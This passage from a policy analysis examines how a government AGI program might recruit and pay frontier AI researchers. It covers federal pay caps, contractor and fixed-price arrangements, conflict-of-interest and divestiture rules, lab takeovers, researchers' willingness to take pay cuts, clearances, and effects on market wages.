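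The $695,000 cap is 3.5 times the General Schedule ceiling and well above the $438,450 that DARPA can pay, but it is still far too low for a frontier lab's researchers. In the 2,000-person program costed earlier, the contractor would have to cover pay above the cap from other sources. This would take about $1.7 billion a year for the 1,400 technical staff and $0.5 billion for the ten people on top-tier packages, which together make up two-thirds of the whole payroll. The actual shortfall would be a little smaller, because the $1.9 million assumed for each technical employee includes payroll tax and some benefits that do not count toward the cap.

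The contractor could cover the gap from its fee, the profit the government allows it. An extra $2.2 billion would be about 5% of a program that spends $40 billion on compute and $3.3 billion on staff. Auditors and legislators might well question why the fee was paying for salaries the law excludes.

The more honest solution is an exception to the cap, which the head of an agency can grant for "scientists, engineers, or other specialists" if the agency needs it to keep access to their skills. The law sets no upper limit on pay under an exception. According to the Federal Register (2014), the agency must consider how much public money each person would receive and what work they would do. Exceptions must also be "narrowly targeted", and 1,400 of them in one program may not qualify. The White House budget office must report to Congress every year on what each excepted employee receives and does,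 which could be a problem for a secret program.

No agency used this power in fiscal year 2014 or 2015, according to *FAR Council Finalizes Rule Capping Allowable Compensation for All Employees*. The need was smaller then, because few scientists earned more than $487,000.

The government may refuse to reimburse a salary even if it is below the cap or covered by an exception. The White House's *Contractor Employee Compensation Cap Overview* says that pay below the cap must still be reasonable for the job. A contractor could defend pay of $1.9 million by pointing to what Anthropic and OpenAI spend on staff. Federal cost rules exclude pay whose value depends on changes in a company's share price, so a contractor probably could not bill the government for notional shares and would have to use deferred cash or bonuses.

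### How the Manhattan Project paid its scientists

The Manhattan Project used a contractor too. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, and Robert Oppenheimer, who led Los Alamos, first planned to make the scientists Army officers. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, two physicists they wanted to recruit, objected, and most of the senior scientists stayed civilians. The University of California became their employer in 1943 under a contract with the Army.

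The National Research Council's *Managing for High-Quality Science and Engineering at the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2013) notes that contractors have run Los Alamos and the two other weapons laboratories ever since. The university still helps run Los Alamos through Triad, a nonprofit partnership, according to Defense Daily's *Returning Nuke Weapons Lab to Non-Profit Structure Key in Big Contract Win*.

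At Los Alamos, the general principle for scientists' pay was that nobody should gain or lose by joining. Most received about what they had earned before, with an adjustment for academics whose universities paid them for only part of the year. Technicians got the going rate for their trade, so some earned more than young physicists. The Army also assigned enlisted soldiers with technical training to the laboratory, where they did work similar to the civilians' for a soldier's pay.

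Los Alamos accounted for about $74 million, or 4%, of the roughly $1.9 billion that the Manhattan Project had spent by the end of 1945, and that covered buildings and equipment as well as pay. Most of the rest went to the plants that produced uranium and plutonium.

The same pay principle would be expensive today. The wartime government could easily match a professor's salary, but matching an Anthropic researcher's pay would cost around $1.9 million a year, plus compensation for unvested stock. The Manhattan Project didn't have to compete with private bomb builders for physicists, and it could draft young scientists who turned it down. Its history supports using a contractor but provides little evidence about whether researchers would accept less money now.

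### Buying the work at a fixed price

The cap on reimbursed pay applies to contracts above a minimum size, but the U.S. Code exempts fixed-price contracts without cost incentives and firm fixed-price purchases of commercial products or services. If the government agrees to pay a frontier lab a fixed $5 billion for a year's work, the lab can pay its researchers $1 million or $100 million each. The staff keep their shares, which continue to vest, and the public accounts show only the contract price.

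The government already buys AI this way on a much smaller scale. In June 2025, the Department of Defense gave OpenAI an agreement worth a fixed $200 million to develop prototype AI tools. The agreement was an "other transaction", a type that Congress exempted from most procurement rules.

A fixed price suits a product that both sides can describe in advance, which nobody can do for AGI. If a lab expects the work to cost $10 billion but thinks it could cost $15 billion, it will want extra to cover the risk. A 20% margin would be $2 billion, which is most of the $2.6 billion that 2,000 people cost at Anthropic's average. The government could reduce the margin by promising to pay more if costs rise, but the contract would no longer have a fixed price and the cap could apply. It could instead buy one stage at a time, for example by paying $1 billion for each model that passes agreed tests.

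The larger problem is controlling who does the work. A lab could move its best researchers off the government's project and onto its own next model, and a government paying a fixed price would have trouble noticing. The contract could name the researchers who must work on the project, as consulting contracts often do, but it could not stop them from resigning.

### Talent subsidies in South Korea and Japan

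A government can also subsidize companies that build their own models. South Korea does this through its Sovereign AI Foundation Model project, for which it chose five teams in 2025. It mainly offers computing power and data, but also has a budget for talent. A team that recruits leading researchers from abroad can receive up to ₩2 billion a year toward the researchers' pay and research costs. That is about $1.4 million, roughly what one average Anthropic employee costs.

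The subsidy might help a Korean company bring home an expatriate researcher who already wants to return, but it could not pay for a team. It costs the state very little because the company remains the employer and pays the rest of the salary. Japan's GENIAC program, which began in 2024, mostly subsidizes computing for companies that develop models, and the companies pay their own staff.

### Borrowing people from the labs

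In a secondment, someone works for the government temporarily while keeping a job elsewhere. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, US agencies can borrow staff from universities, nonprofits and contractor-operated research centers, but not from ordinary companies. The Department of Defense has a separate exchange program for company employees. The company keeps paying them and may not pass the cost on to the government through its contracts. This makes the secondment free to taxpayers, but a lab would be giving up a researcher worth $1.9 million a year and would presumably want some influence or goodwill in return.

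Without a special law like that one, a lab could not top up a government salary, because 18 U.S.C. 209 makes it a crime for a private party to pay a federal employee for doing their government job. The ban does not cover "special government employees", who are temporary staff expected to work no more than 130 days in a year. They can keep a private job and its salary. But 130 days is about half a working year, so a program that needs the equivalent of 1,000 full-time researchers would have to find about 2,000 of these temporary staff.

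The US Army has gone further by making technology executives part-time officers. Its reserve unit Detachment 201 began in June 2025 with four lieutenant colonels, including Andrew Bosworth of Meta and Kevin Weil, then at OpenAI. A year later, the Army announced three more in *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). They advise generals on subjects such as munitions supply and counter-drone technology. The Army has also cut the time needed to bring in such officers from more than 18 months to about six.

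Pay is almost irrelevant to these officers. A part-time lieutenant colonel with no previous service earns roughly $10,000 a year, according to *Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), and Shyam Sankar of Palantir, who sold $367.9 million of the company's stock in 2024, is giving his Army pay to charity.

But The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers* gives the officers' minimum commitment as only 112 hours a year. At that minimum, all seven together would work 784 hours, or about 40% of one full-time job. The scheme is a cheap way to get advice from people who would not take a government salary, but it could not staff a laboratory.

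It has also drawn complaints about conflicts of interest. The 2025 report found that the first four officers would not step aside from their companies' dealings with the Department of Defense. The Army now says they must stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests. The Democracy Defenders Fund, a watchdog group, has asked the department's inspector general to investigate the appointments.

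Borrowing staff from nonprofits can also draw such complaints. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes criticism of White House technology staff for their ties to a nonprofit whose funder was a major investor in Anthropic.

### Conflicts of interest

The main US conflict-of-interest rule, 18 U.S.C. 208, is a criminal law. A person breaks it when all of the following are true:

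- They work for the executive branch, even as a special government employee.
- They take part personally and substantially in a particular matter, such as a contract or a regulation aimed at one industry.
- They know that they have a financial interest in the matter, and the matter would affect that interest directly and predictably.

The interests of a spouse, a minor child, an outside employer or a company with which the person is discussing a job count as the person's own. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five years if the violation is willful.

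A researcher might join the program as a federal employee while still owning $20 million of vested Anthropic shares. If she advised her manager on whether the program should license Anthropic's model or train its own, she could be committing a crime, even if her advice was excellent and cost Anthropic money. A researcher on loan from Anthropic would have the same problem even if he owned no shares, because Anthropic would still employ him.

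She could step aside from any decision that affects Anthropic. This can work for an adviser on munitions, but an AI program makes such decisions all the time, when it buys chips, chooses partners or decides what to publish. A researcher who has to sit out most of them can contribute little.

Selling the shares, known as divestiture, removes that conflict completely. If she paid almost nothing for them, the federal tax on selling $20 million of stock would be about $4.8 million at the top rate of 23.8%. Congress did not want this tax to keep people out of government, so section 1043 of the tax code lets them postpone it. She would first ask her agency's ethics official to request a certificate of divestiture from the Office of Government Ethics. After the sale, she would have 60 days to put the money into US government bonds or diversified funds. She would owe the tax only when she sold those.

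If she held the new investments for four years and could earn 4% interest in the meantime, the delay would be worth about $700,000 to her. It would cost the Treasury a similar amount, or around $200 million for 300 people with the same holdings, and none of that would appear in the program's budget.

The tax deferral has several limits. A recruit must have the certificate of divestiture before she sells, and special government employees cannot get one. The deferral covers gains on property but not pay, so she would owe ordinary income tax on any money the program gave her to replace unvested stock. It also does not help with the unvested shares, because she cannot sell them until she owns them. If she kept a right to receive them later, she would still have a financial interest in the company.

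She may not be able to sell all her vested shares either. Even after Anthropic reports its 2026 earnings, the limits on staff sales would prevent her from selling 55% of them, or $11 million of her $20 million. An Office of Government Ethics form gives Senate-confirmed officials three months to carry out their ethics agreements unless the agreement sets a different deadline, so a program would have to time its hiring to the dates when staff can sell.

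The remaining option is a waiver, which an official can grant in advance if the person's interest is "not so substantial" that it would be likely to affect the integrity of their work. NOTUS's *‘Huge Red Flag’* describes how the Securities and Exchange Commission used this reasoning to grant a waiver to an employee with interests in technology companies, and hid the employee's name from the public.

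Restrictions on selling private stock have also justified an exemption. *Elon Musk's Grok Has Friends in High Places* reports that a former employee of Musk's company xAI who joined the US patent office was allowed to keep his shares, worth less than $1 million, because xAI limits transfers. It would be much harder to call the average Anthropic employee's equity an insubstantial interest. It was worth $43.9 million at the IPO price, more than 220 years' pay at the General Schedule ceiling.

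A holding can also grow well beyond the value assumed when a waiver was granted. The Guardian's *US defense official overseeing AI reaped millions selling xAI stock* reports that Emil Michael, who oversees the Pentagon's AI work, made a profit of up to $24 million on an xAI stake. Raw Story's *Trump official in legal hot water after murky $24 million stock sale* puts the stake's disclosed value at between $500,000 and $1 million. Michael sold it after the Pentagon reached an agreement with xAI. The profit does not by itself show that he broke the law, but hiring hundreds of former lab employees could lead to many similar news stories.

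Another advantage of a contractor-operated laboratory is that Section 208 does not normally cover a contractor's employees, so its researchers could keep their Anthropic shares unless the contract prohibited it. But a researcher with $20 million in Anthropic shares would still have a reason to favor the company. Gallo notes that federally funded centers must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, and a sponsor would probably also want the contract to limit personal holdings.

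Recruits also face the risk that the government job will no longer be available after they sell their stock. In April 2026, the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, then chose someone else before he had finished the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). A program could reduce this risk by signing a binding contract with recruits before asking them to give up stock.

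### A new public body with its own pay scale

A legislature can create a public body and let it set its own salaries. Britain did this with the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds speculative research. ARIA's staff are not civil servants, and the 2022 act that created the agency lets it decide what to pay them. A minister can give ARIA directions on national security but otherwise has little say over which research it supports. An AGI program would probably need much closer supervision, since almost everything it did would affect national security.

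Freedom to set pay is of little use without the budget to fund it. Britain initially committed £800 million to ARIA over several years. At the £2.3 million that OpenAI's British subsidiary spends per employee, this would cover about 340 people for one year, with nothing left for research. ARIA also took almost three years to set up, from the funding announcement in March 2020 to its formal start in January 2023. A similar delay would hurt an AGI program, though it is much shorter than the eight years that the DHS cybersecurity pay system needed.

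The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the US government, can pay far more than ordinary federal agencies. Its board considers what comparable employers pay, and its chief executive has received about $10 million a year. This pay is easier to defend because it comes from electricity sales instead of taxes. Even so, in 2020 President Trump fired the board's chairman and complained that the chief executive earned far too much. An AGI program that used public money to pay hundreds of people more than $1 million each would be harder to defend.

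Congress could write a similar exemption for an AGI agency, with a fixed number of highly paid posts. Section 208 would still cover the agency's staff, as it covers TVA's, so they would have to sell their lab stock or get waivers unless Congress changed that rule too.

### Taking over the labs

If the government bought a lab or took control of it, the researchers could keep their employer, their contracts and possibly their shares. No pay cap would apply automatically. When the US government took a stake of almost 80% in the insurer AIG in 2008, AIG's staff did not become civil servants.

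The main cost of this route would be buying the company. At its IPO valuation, all of Anthropic would cost about $1.5 trillion, or more than six years of Berg and Ho's $230 billion annual budget. A bare majority would cost about $750 billion, before any premium. Seizing the company would not avoid this cost, because the US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Most of the spending would be an investment rather than a wage cost, since the government would own a valuable business afterward.

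If the government bought every share of the company, it would have to replace the staff's stock, most simply with cash paid on the original vesting dates at the takeover price. Anthropic's restricted stock units were worth $85.2 billion at the IPO, and the purchase price would normally have to cover them. If the government bought only a majority, the remaining shares could keep trading and staff could keep theirs. But if the government then decided, for security reasons, that the company must stop selling its models, those shares could suddenly lose much of their value, wiping out much of the staff's pay.

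Merging several labs would also require deciding how much each company's stock is worth. If a lab valued at $1.5 trillion merged with one valued at $1 trillion, the first lab's shareholders would get 60% of the new company. Researchers at the second lab might think their lab was about to overtake the first, and some might leave over the terms.

Rules on contractor pay could prevent the government from reimbursing bonuses meant to keep staff through a takeover. If the merged company had a cost-reimbursement contract with the government, 41 U.S.C. 4304 would bar it from charging the government for "golden parachutes", which are payments above normal severance that depend on a change of ownership. Investors could fund these payments instead, or the government could include them in the purchase price.

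AIG's experience suggests that politics can limit pay even when the law does not. In March 2009, the company paid about $165 million in retention bonuses that it had promised before the government rescued it, many of them to staff in the division that had nearly ruined it. In response, the House voted to tax bonuses at rescued companies at 90%, though the bill never became law. Later that year, the Treasury official in charge of pay at the companies with the largest rescues limited most top employees' cash salaries to $500,000 and moved much of their pay into stock they could not sell immediately.

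The public might be more forgiving of high pay at an AGI lab, because its researchers would not have caused a financial crisis. But $165 million is less than the reported value of Matt Deitke's package alone, and a government that owned the lab would have to explain every package like it.

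## Whether researchers would work for less

A program would have less need to match frontier-lab pay if researchers were willing to accept less. Economists use the term compensating differentials for pay gaps that make up for other differences between jobs. Employers pay extra for conditions that workers dislike, such as night shifts, and can pay less for conditions they enjoy. A researcher will join a public AGI program if

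program pay + *v* ≥ lab pay,

where *v* is how much the program's other conditions are worth to that person each year, compared with the lab's. Someone who earns $1.9 million at a lab and values public service at $500,000 a year would move for $1.4 million. Someone who would need an extra $500,000 to put up with a remote, secret site would ask for $2.4 million.

### What scientists pay to publish

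In 2004 the economist Scott Stern estimated how much pay scientists give up to be allowed to publish their work. He studied postdoctoral biologists with several job offers and compared the offers made to each person. Comparing offers to the same person matters because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose a strong scientist turns down $200,000 from a firm that forbids publishing and takes $160,000 from one that allows it. That scientist gives up $40,000, or 20%, to publish. But if a weaker scientist's only offer is $130,000 from a firm that forbids it, comparing the two scientists' salaries would suggest that publishing raises pay.

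Stern found that jobs allowing more scientific freedom paid less, with those that let scientists publish paying roughly 20% to 25% less. The pattern held when he left out academic jobs, but it depended on comparing offers made to the same person. His sample was small, and the biologists in it earned far less than $1.9 million, so the percentage may not apply to AI researchers.

Even if researchers accepted 25% less than $1.9 million, their pay would still be about $1.4 million, which is twice the US cap on reimbursed contractor pay and more than three times what DARPA can offer.

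Secrecy would instead raise the pay a program has to offer. If a job that allows publishing pays 25% less than one that forbids it, the secretive employer has to pay a third more than the open one. A program competing with a lab that let its staff publish would then need to offer about $2.5 million per person a year instead of $1.9 million, which adds almost $900 million a year for 1,400 technical staff. This is probably close to a worst case, because the leading labs also keep much of their best work private, and a researcher who already can't publish gives up little by moving to a secret site.

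Researchers also differ a lot in how much they mind restrictions on publishing. *The Price of Silence* used a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists to estimate how much extra pay they would need to accept an industry job that restricted publishing, all else equal. Some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who valued publishing mainly as a way to get their next job wanted less compensation than those who wanted to advance science. Abler and better-trained scientists wanted more, which is a problem for a secret program.

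### Who has joined the public AI institutes

The best evidence that some AI researchers will take a large pay cut comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. Apart from senior leaders, its staff earn at most £145,000 (about $195,000), and many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a *New York Times* article. Some call the job a "tour of duty". Xander Davies, an American who leads the team that attacks models' safeguards, joined after Harvard instead of taking a tech job in San Francisco.

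Several of the AI Security Institute's leaders have worked at frontier labs. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. The institute says its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. An advertisement for a *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* on its model transparency team also mentions colleagues from Anthropic.

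The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, gave up much more than a salary when he sold his early stake in Anthropic after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. The Star puts the company's value at about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and a possible $900 billion by May 2026. A $1 million stake held over that period could have grown to as much as $225 million, before dilution from new shares. Hogarth called the choice "expensive" but right.

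The institute also had to hire quickly. AI specialists expect to go from application to starting work in about a week, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The commission, which regulates civil service hiring, let the institute fill some specialist posts without the usual open competition, as long as it interviewed candidates several times and reported on how it used the exemption. A program that needs security clearances would struggle to hire that fast, even with the same exemption.

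It is hard to tell how well the institute keeps its researchers, but its directors have changed at least twice. Adam Beaumont, formerly of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 30, 2026, when the institute published its *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), the directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. Leung is still there, and became vice-chair in September, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

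The American center has had a much worse year. Before the Commerce Department renamed it, the center had recruited Paul Christiano, a well-known former OpenAI researcher, to lead its safety work. But in April 2026 the administration pushed out Collin Burns after four days as director because of his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, Mitchell reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on July 20 that Fall had resigned after three months.

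The center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still had no permanent leader in November, and other staff had left too. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its own offices.

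The center has also stopped publishing its research. Stern's results suggest this will make it less attractive to scientists. The U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026) argues that open findings help future researchers and the wider field. Low pay is probably not the center's only recruitment problem, since a researcher who saw what happened to Burns might reasonably refuse the job at any salary the government could offer.

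People also move from government to the labs. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, took a role at Anthropic and planned to remain chair of the research agency ARIA. In a September 4 letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), House of Commons committee chair Chi Onwurah described the Anthropic role as global lobbying and called holding both positions a clear conflict of interest. Clifford had quit ARIA by September 7 (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*).

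Glenn Lockwood, who left a national laboratory's computing center and later joined Microsoft, thinks government should accept constant turnover and plan for it. He suggests sabbaticals and joint appointments with companies. He doubts that promises of work-life balance help much, because highly motivated people overwork wherever they are and many large tech companies also offer such balance.

Short tours would require constant recruitment. If 1,400 technical staff stayed for two years each, the program would have to hire 700 people a year, about seven times the British institute's entire technical staff.

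### Testing models and building them

The British institute tests models that companies have built, which is a different job from building them. The Star reports that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained. Someone could therefore work there for years without learning how to run a frontier training project.

Evaluators also depend on the labs for access to models. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in April. By late September, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to withhold new models from it, according to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month. A program that trained its own models wouldn't need the labs' permission to study them, though it would need far more compute and more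 people who have trained models.

The two jobs probably also appeal to different people. Davies's team finds flaws and reports them to the companies, which try to fix them, so its members can see themselves as a check on the industry. Builders in a public AGI program would add another competitor to the race, and mostly couldn't talk about their work. Evaluators therefore probably accept a larger pay cut than builders would.

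A building program could offer researchers a lot of compute, which the institute can't. With a $40 billion annual compute budget and 1,400 technical staff, it would spend about $29 million a year on compute per technical employee. Anthropic spends about $15 million if half of its 5,300 employees are technical, and much of that goes to serving customers. A researcher who spends half the week waiting for chips might accept a large pay cut to get more compute.

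### How many people come at each level of pay

About 100 technical people work at the British institute for around $195,000 or less, but they are presumably among those who value the work most. A larger program would have to attract people who value it less.

Junior researchers are the easiest group for a government to afford. Epoch AI estimates that they earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is within DARPA's ceiling. If that figure leaves out some of their stock, the real gap between lab and government pay is bigger. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000, so an American program's pay could look good to them, but few could expect to get a US security clearance.

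There is very little evidence about more senior people, so the table uses invented numbers to show how the cost rises. It assumes that 5,000 qualified researchers could each earn $1.9 million at a lab and that the program pays everyone the same salary.

| Program salary | Researchers willing to join | Annual pay bill | Cost of each additional researcher |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $200,000 | 100 | $20 million | $200,000 |
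| $700,000 | 400 | $280 million | $870,000 |
| $1.4 million | 900 | $1.26 billion | $1.96 million |
| $1.9 million | 1,400 | $2.66 billion | $2.8 million |

Hiring the last 500 researchers costs $2.8 million per person, although each earns $1.9 million, because the program must also raise the pay of the 900 who would have come for less. The program could avoid these raises by paying each person only what it took to hire them, roughly as Los Alamos did when it matched scientists' previous earnings. In this example, paying each group the lowest salary in the table that it would accept would cut the bill from $2.66 billion to $1.88 billion. But a researcher earning $200,000 would probably become unhappy before long if a colleague earned $1.9 million for the same work.

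### Citizenship, location and secrecy

Higher pay won't help the program hire people it can't legally employ on secret work. The US government normally gives access to classified information only to citizens, with narrow exceptions for foreigners who have rare skills. Naturalized citizens can qualify, but foreign relatives or foreign financial ties can delay or end the clearance process.

This rule would affect AI research especially severely if, as Harris and Harris heard, well over half of frontier-lab researchers were born abroad. Most Chinese researchers who move to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI. Many are now part of the American talent pool, but a US program racing China would probably be wary of hiring them.

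Britain's institute can at least put an American in charge of a team. Its office is in central London, and it expects transparency researchers to come in three days a week, with occasional periods of remote work. Harris and Harris would put their project far from any large city. A researcher whose partner has a career in San Francisco might turn down a job there even for twice the pay.

These limits multiply. Suppose that 10,000 people in the United States have the right skills, 60% of them were born abroad, and a third of those have become citizens. That leaves 6,000 citizens. If 85% of them could get a clearance, half of those would move, and 60% of the rest would accept the secrecy and the project's aim, the pool shrinks to 1,530. To hire 1,400 technical staff, the program would have to persuade more than 90% of them to join.

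These percentages are guesses, except for the foreign-born share, which is in line with what Harris and Harris heard. Combining them may also understate the pool, since people who would accept secrecy are probably more willing than average to move. Still, relaxing a condition might help recruitment more than raising pay. If the program used a site near San Francisco and 80% of cleared researchers were willing to work there, the pool would grow from 1,530 to about 2,450.

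A program could also split the work so that only people who handle the most sensitive material need clearances. This would let it hire foreign researchers for basic research and tool-building. But research teams work less well when some members can't see the results, and the most valuable secrets may be in the training methods that everyone needs to know.

### Objections to the work itself

Two surveys from before ChatGPT suggest that many AI specialists would consider some kinds of government work. In 2020 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported that most of the US AI professionals it surveyed felt positive or neutral about projects funded by the Defense Department. They were more willing to work on humanitarian uses.

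The other survey, which Baobao Zhang and colleagues published in 2021, drew answers from 524 researchers who had presented work at leading machine-learning conferences. Respondents trusted scientific and international organizations to manage AI in the public interest, but had little trust in national militaries. They overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but objected less to work on military logistics.

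These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the labs have changed a great deal since the surveys and building AGI for a state raises different objections than a logistics contract does. The surveys still suggest that a civilian program would recruit more easily than a military one, which would favor the Department of Energy over the Department of Defense.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic shows how strong objections to the aim can be. He left after four months, two months before any of his stock would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (September 9, 2026). He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he worried that the pressure to race would force companies to cut corners.

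A government that joined the race would be unlikely to win over someone with these views by offering more money. It might do better if its project replaced the private race, as Hastings-Woodhouse's centralized project would, and if researchers believed the project would stop when a system looked dangerous. But such a project would put off researchers who mainly fear concentrated state power. A program's aim could therefore lead some researchers to accept lower pay and others to refuse to join at all, and it is hard to predict which group would be larger.

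### Researchers who already have enough money

Coxon still had equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, which may have made it easier for him to leave Anthropic with nothing. Many lab employees are now in a similar position. Hill.com estimates that up to 2,800 Anthropic employees hold more than $10 million in stock.

Suppose a researcher who could earn $2 million a year at a lab is considering two years in a public program that pays $400,000 a year. She would give up $3.2 million before tax. If she has $1 million now and saves everything she earns, she will finish with $1.8 million instead of $5 million, or 64% less. If she has $40 million now, she will finish with $40.8 million instead of $44 million, which is only 7% less and would barely affect how she lives.

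Wealthy researchers can afford to work for less, but they are also harder to recruit with money. An extra $1 million a year means little to a researcher with $40 million, so the program would have to offer her better work, more compute or a cause she believes in. She could also retire or start a company. Some of her wealth may be in unvested stock, which would give her a strong reason to stay at the lab for another few years, and conflict-of-interest rules might force her to sell shares she expects to rise.

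The best time to recruit rich employees on government salaries may therefore be a few years after their company goes public, once their stock has vested and they have been able to sell some of it. For Anthropic, that would mean around 2028 to 2030, which may be too late for governments that want to start now.

### How the program would change the price of researchers

All the wage bills above are calculated as if the program could hire at current market pay. But trying to hire 1,400 people from a pool of 10,000, or 14% of it, would push pay up.

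How much pay would have to rise depends on how sharply the labs cut their demand for researchers as pay goes up. If every 1% rise in pay makes the labs employ 0.5% fewer researchers, and no new researchers enter the field in the short run, pay would have to rise by about 28% to free 1,400 people. A $1.9 million researcher would then cost about $2.4 million, and the program's bill for technical staff would increase from $2.66 billion to $3.4 billion. If the labs instead employed 2% fewer researchers for every 1% rise in pay, pay would have to rise by only about 7%.

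The labs would also pay more for everyone they kept. In the 28% case, their remaining 8,600 researchers would cost an extra $4.6 billion a year, about six times the program's own extra cost. None of that would appear in the public budget, although the public would bear some of it through higher prices or lower corporate tax revenue. Public institutes such as Britain's would also find hiring harder. Over several years, high pay should attract more physicists, mathematicians and software engineers into AI, which would reverse some of the increase in pay.

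A state that merged the labs would push researchers' pay down, because the labs would no longer bid against each other. If two labs each think a researcher is worth $4 million a year, bidding can push his pay close to that. If the state combines them and his best remaining offer is $1 million from a trading firm, it can keep him for slightly more than $1 million. US technology companies have tried to weaken this kind of competition before. In 2015 Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit over agreements not to recruit each other's staff.

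Using that power to cut pay could cost the project more than it saves. Suppose the merged project has 5,000 researchers at $1.9 million each, for a total of $9.5 billion. If it cuts their pay by 20% and one in ten leaves, the remaining 4,500 cost $6.84 billion, a saving of nearly $2.7 billion. But with a compute budget of $230 billion, losing those 500 researchers would cancel the saving if it made the chips 1.2% less productive. The people who left would probably include some of the best, since they would have the most offers from startups and foreign labs.

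The merged project could use its position more cautiously by keeping existing pay and refusing to match extreme offers. This would hold down the cost of top-tier packages without driving out other staff. It would work only while the state kept rival employers out of the market, and a researcher who moved to a lab abroad could still restart the bidding.
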